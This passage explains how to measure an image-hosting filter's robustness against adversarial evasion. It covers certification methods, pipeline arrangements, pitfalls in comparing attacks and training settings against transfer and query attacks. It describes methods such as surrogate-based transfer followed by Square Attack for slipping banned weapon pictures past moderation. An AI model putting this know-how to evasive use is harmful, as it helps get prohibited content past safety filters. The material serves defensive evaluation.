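The 300 failures prove nothing about any other attack. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes strict robustness, where no permitted change works, from *probabilistic robustness*, where at most a share κ of random permitted changes work. A filter could be probabilistically robust with κ at one in a billion and still fail on every picture that someone deliberately attacks.

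*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* recommends publishing failures together with the search that produced them, so that readers can see which attackers the result covers.

### Certified guarantees

Proofs for individual pictures give a lower bound on the robust rate. If the host can prove for each of 120 of the 300 remaining pictures that no permitted change gets it through, the robust rate on the test set lies between 12% and 30%.

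*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes two main ways to obtain such proofs, or certificates. *Interval bound propagation* works with ranges instead of single values. Suppose a unit doubles its first input and subtracts its second. If the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Carrying such ranges through every layer gives a range for the final score, and if all of it lies above the filter's threshold, no permitted change can evade the filter. The ranges tend to become too wide, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an evasion exists. The method also takes a lot of time and memory on large networks and restricts their design.

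*Randomised smoothing* suits almost any network. The system classifies many copies of a picture, each with random noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common class. Let p₁ be a cautious low estimate of the share of copies that get this class, and p₂ a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. Then no change with an ℓ₂ norm below

r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Because p₁ and p₂ come from samples, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

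With σ at 0.25, p₁ at 99% and p₂ at 1%, r is 0.58. For comparison, changing every value of a 224×224 colour picture by 4/255, which is barely visible, produces a perturbation with an ℓ₂ norm of about 6.1. A nearly unanimous vote, with p₁ at 99.99% and p₂ at 0.01%, raises r only to 0.93. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify.

Cullen and colleagues complain mainly that users misunderstand what a certificate guarantees. A certificate means that small changes to a picture won't change the classifier's answer, but that answer may still be wrong. A classifier that calls everything "harmless" would get a certificate for every picture. An adversarial example can also have a certificate for its wrong answer. This isn't a problem in a test with known labels, because the tester counts only certified rejections of banned pictures. On live uploads, the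 host doesn't know the true label, so it can't use a certificate to tell whether someone has tampered with a picture.

A certificate also covers only the stated kind of change, so one for small ℓ₂ changes usually doesn't cover rotating the picture. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use certificates to see where not to search, so a host should keep them private.

### From one stage to the whole pipeline

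Whether a result for one stage carries over to the pipeline depends on how the stages combine:

| Arrangement | One stage accepts an altered picture | One stage provably rejects every permitted version |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage must accept | another stage may still reject it | the filter rejects them all |
| The fast classifier can accept early | an early acceptance evades the filter | a proof about the slow classifier holds only for pictures that always reach it |
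| A router picks the classifier | an evasion only if the picture reaches that classifier | holds only if the router always picks that classifier |

In the first arrangement, a proof that one stage is robust also applies to the whole system, but a successful attack on one stage doesn't show that the whole system can be evaded. Multiplying the stages' separate success rates doesn't reliably give the system's rate, because their failures may be correlated. With a router, each result applies to the system only when combined with a result about the router. A misrouting rate, such as the 90% in Gmail's case, doesn't by itself set an upper limit on the filter's robust rate.

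For a classifier's certificate to apply to the original upload, a change to the upload must also stay within the certified limit after preprocessing. Resizing that only drops pixels can't enlarge a change, so the certificate still holds. Rounding to 16 brightness levels can turn a change of 1/255 into one of 17/255, so a certificate for changes of up to 16/255 at the classifier's input doesn't cover even a 1/255 change to the upload.

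The attacker's access matters in a similar way. Carlini and colleagues note that a filter that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse doesn't hold.

### Pitfalls in comparing attacks

The upper bound on a system's robustness depends on the best attack a tester tries, so errors in ranking attacks make the system look more robust than it is. Suya and colleagues found several such errors in the literature on image classifiers.

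Researchers often give their own attack more resources than the attacks they compare it with. ODS-RGF, which had access to four surrogate models, had looked better than Square Attack, which had none. Suya and colleagues used a simple way to give Square Attack the same surrogates. They first tried an adversarial image transferred from the surrogates and ran Square Attack only where that failed.

| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
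|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | not used | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer, then Square Attack | four | 100% | 117 |

Researchers also tend to compare transfer attacks after the same number of rounds, even though a round of one attack can take twice as long as a round of another. Some rankings reversed when the attacks ran for equal time instead. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success stops improving and comparing them by running time.

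Stopping once the picture fools the surrogates is also a mistake, because in their tests that happened almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. The loss on the surrogates isn't a reliable signal either. On the adversarially trained network, it kept improving long after success on the target had peaked. They found no good rule for when to stop.

Easy tests hide differences between attacks. Almost every attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time on an undefended network when any wrong label counts and the limit on changes to the image is generous. When Suya and colleagues halved that limit to 8/255, some attacks fell below 60%, and on the adversarially trained network the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart. They also found hardly any work on attackers with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although this is probably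 the most common situation in practice. Their tests cover only image classifiers, which they acknowledge are not a security-critical application. Image attacks can reportedly be adapted to malware classifiers, but they see little evidence that people choosing an attack to adapt would rely on extensive tests on images.

### Can the same training protect against both attacks?

A defender who tests against only one kind of attack may make the other kind easier. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied ordinary training settings, mainly the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 pictures with changes of up to 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates, and the query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. The table gives the share of pictures each model classified correctly.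 Some models are ensembles whose members each learned from a separate part of the data.

| Model | No attack | Transfer | Querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| One network, learning rate 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network, jointly tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Three networks, learning rate 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| Three networks, learning rate 0.1 | 92% | 7% | 48% |
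| Five networks, jointly tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| One network, adversarially trained | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Zimmer and Karame found that a low learning rate helped against transfer attacks, by up to 64 percentage points, and a high one helped against query attacks, by up to 28. The 64-point gain is the difference between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.2 or higher for three networks. Compared with the default setting, the gain is 59 points. In the case with the 28-point gain, accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 75% to 92%, so part of the gain comes from a better classifier. On ImageNet, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but cut it from 34% to 12% under query attacks and from 69% to 47% with no attack.

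They argue that a low learning rate makes the loss less smooth, so a query attack needs a smaller change, while images prepared on smooth surrogates transfer less well. Their formula for transfer doesn't predict this drop in transfer by itself. With everything else fixed, its upper limit rises as the target gets less smooth, so the argument depends on the gradients of surrogate and target becoming less alike. They measured this similarity and found that the median cosine fell from about 0.25 towards zero. Smoothness still can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also smooths the loss and did best against both attacks.

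To choose the joint settings, Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of learning rate, batch size and two other settings for high accuracy under whichever attack did more damage. This is the right target, because the robust rate can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies. That rate is about 0% for the default network, at most 30% for the tuned one and at most 68% for the adversarially trained one. Tuning takes much less computation than adversarial training, though. It cut the average training run from 186 passes through the data to 41, whereas adversarial training can take 40 hours on a graphics card.

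The gains against transfer attacks are less certain than those against query attacks. All ten surrogates used default training settings, and an attacker who suspected that the target was trained with a low learning rate could train surrogates the same way. The robustness figures for query attacks apply to a budget of 500 queries and can only fall with a larger one.

### What a sound report states

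A report on the image host's filter should identify the version tested, which stages were running, and whether the host could ban accounts during the test. It should list the permitted changes and say who checked that the evasions still showed weapon advertisements. It should also state what the attacker knew, what replies they received, which surrogates they used, and what data those surrogates were trained on. It should give the attacker's computing time, the number of queries they made, and the number the filter flagged. The report should also include failed attacks, with their settings and the result of a planted-example test, and the share of harmless pictures that the filter rejects.

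For the 1,000 pictures above, the conclusion might read: "We drew 1,000 banned pictures at random from last month's uploads. With changes of up to 8/255, at most 10,000 queries and one hour of computing per picture, we found confirmed evasions for 700. We proved that no such change works on 120 others. The robust rate on this set is therefore between 12% and 30%."
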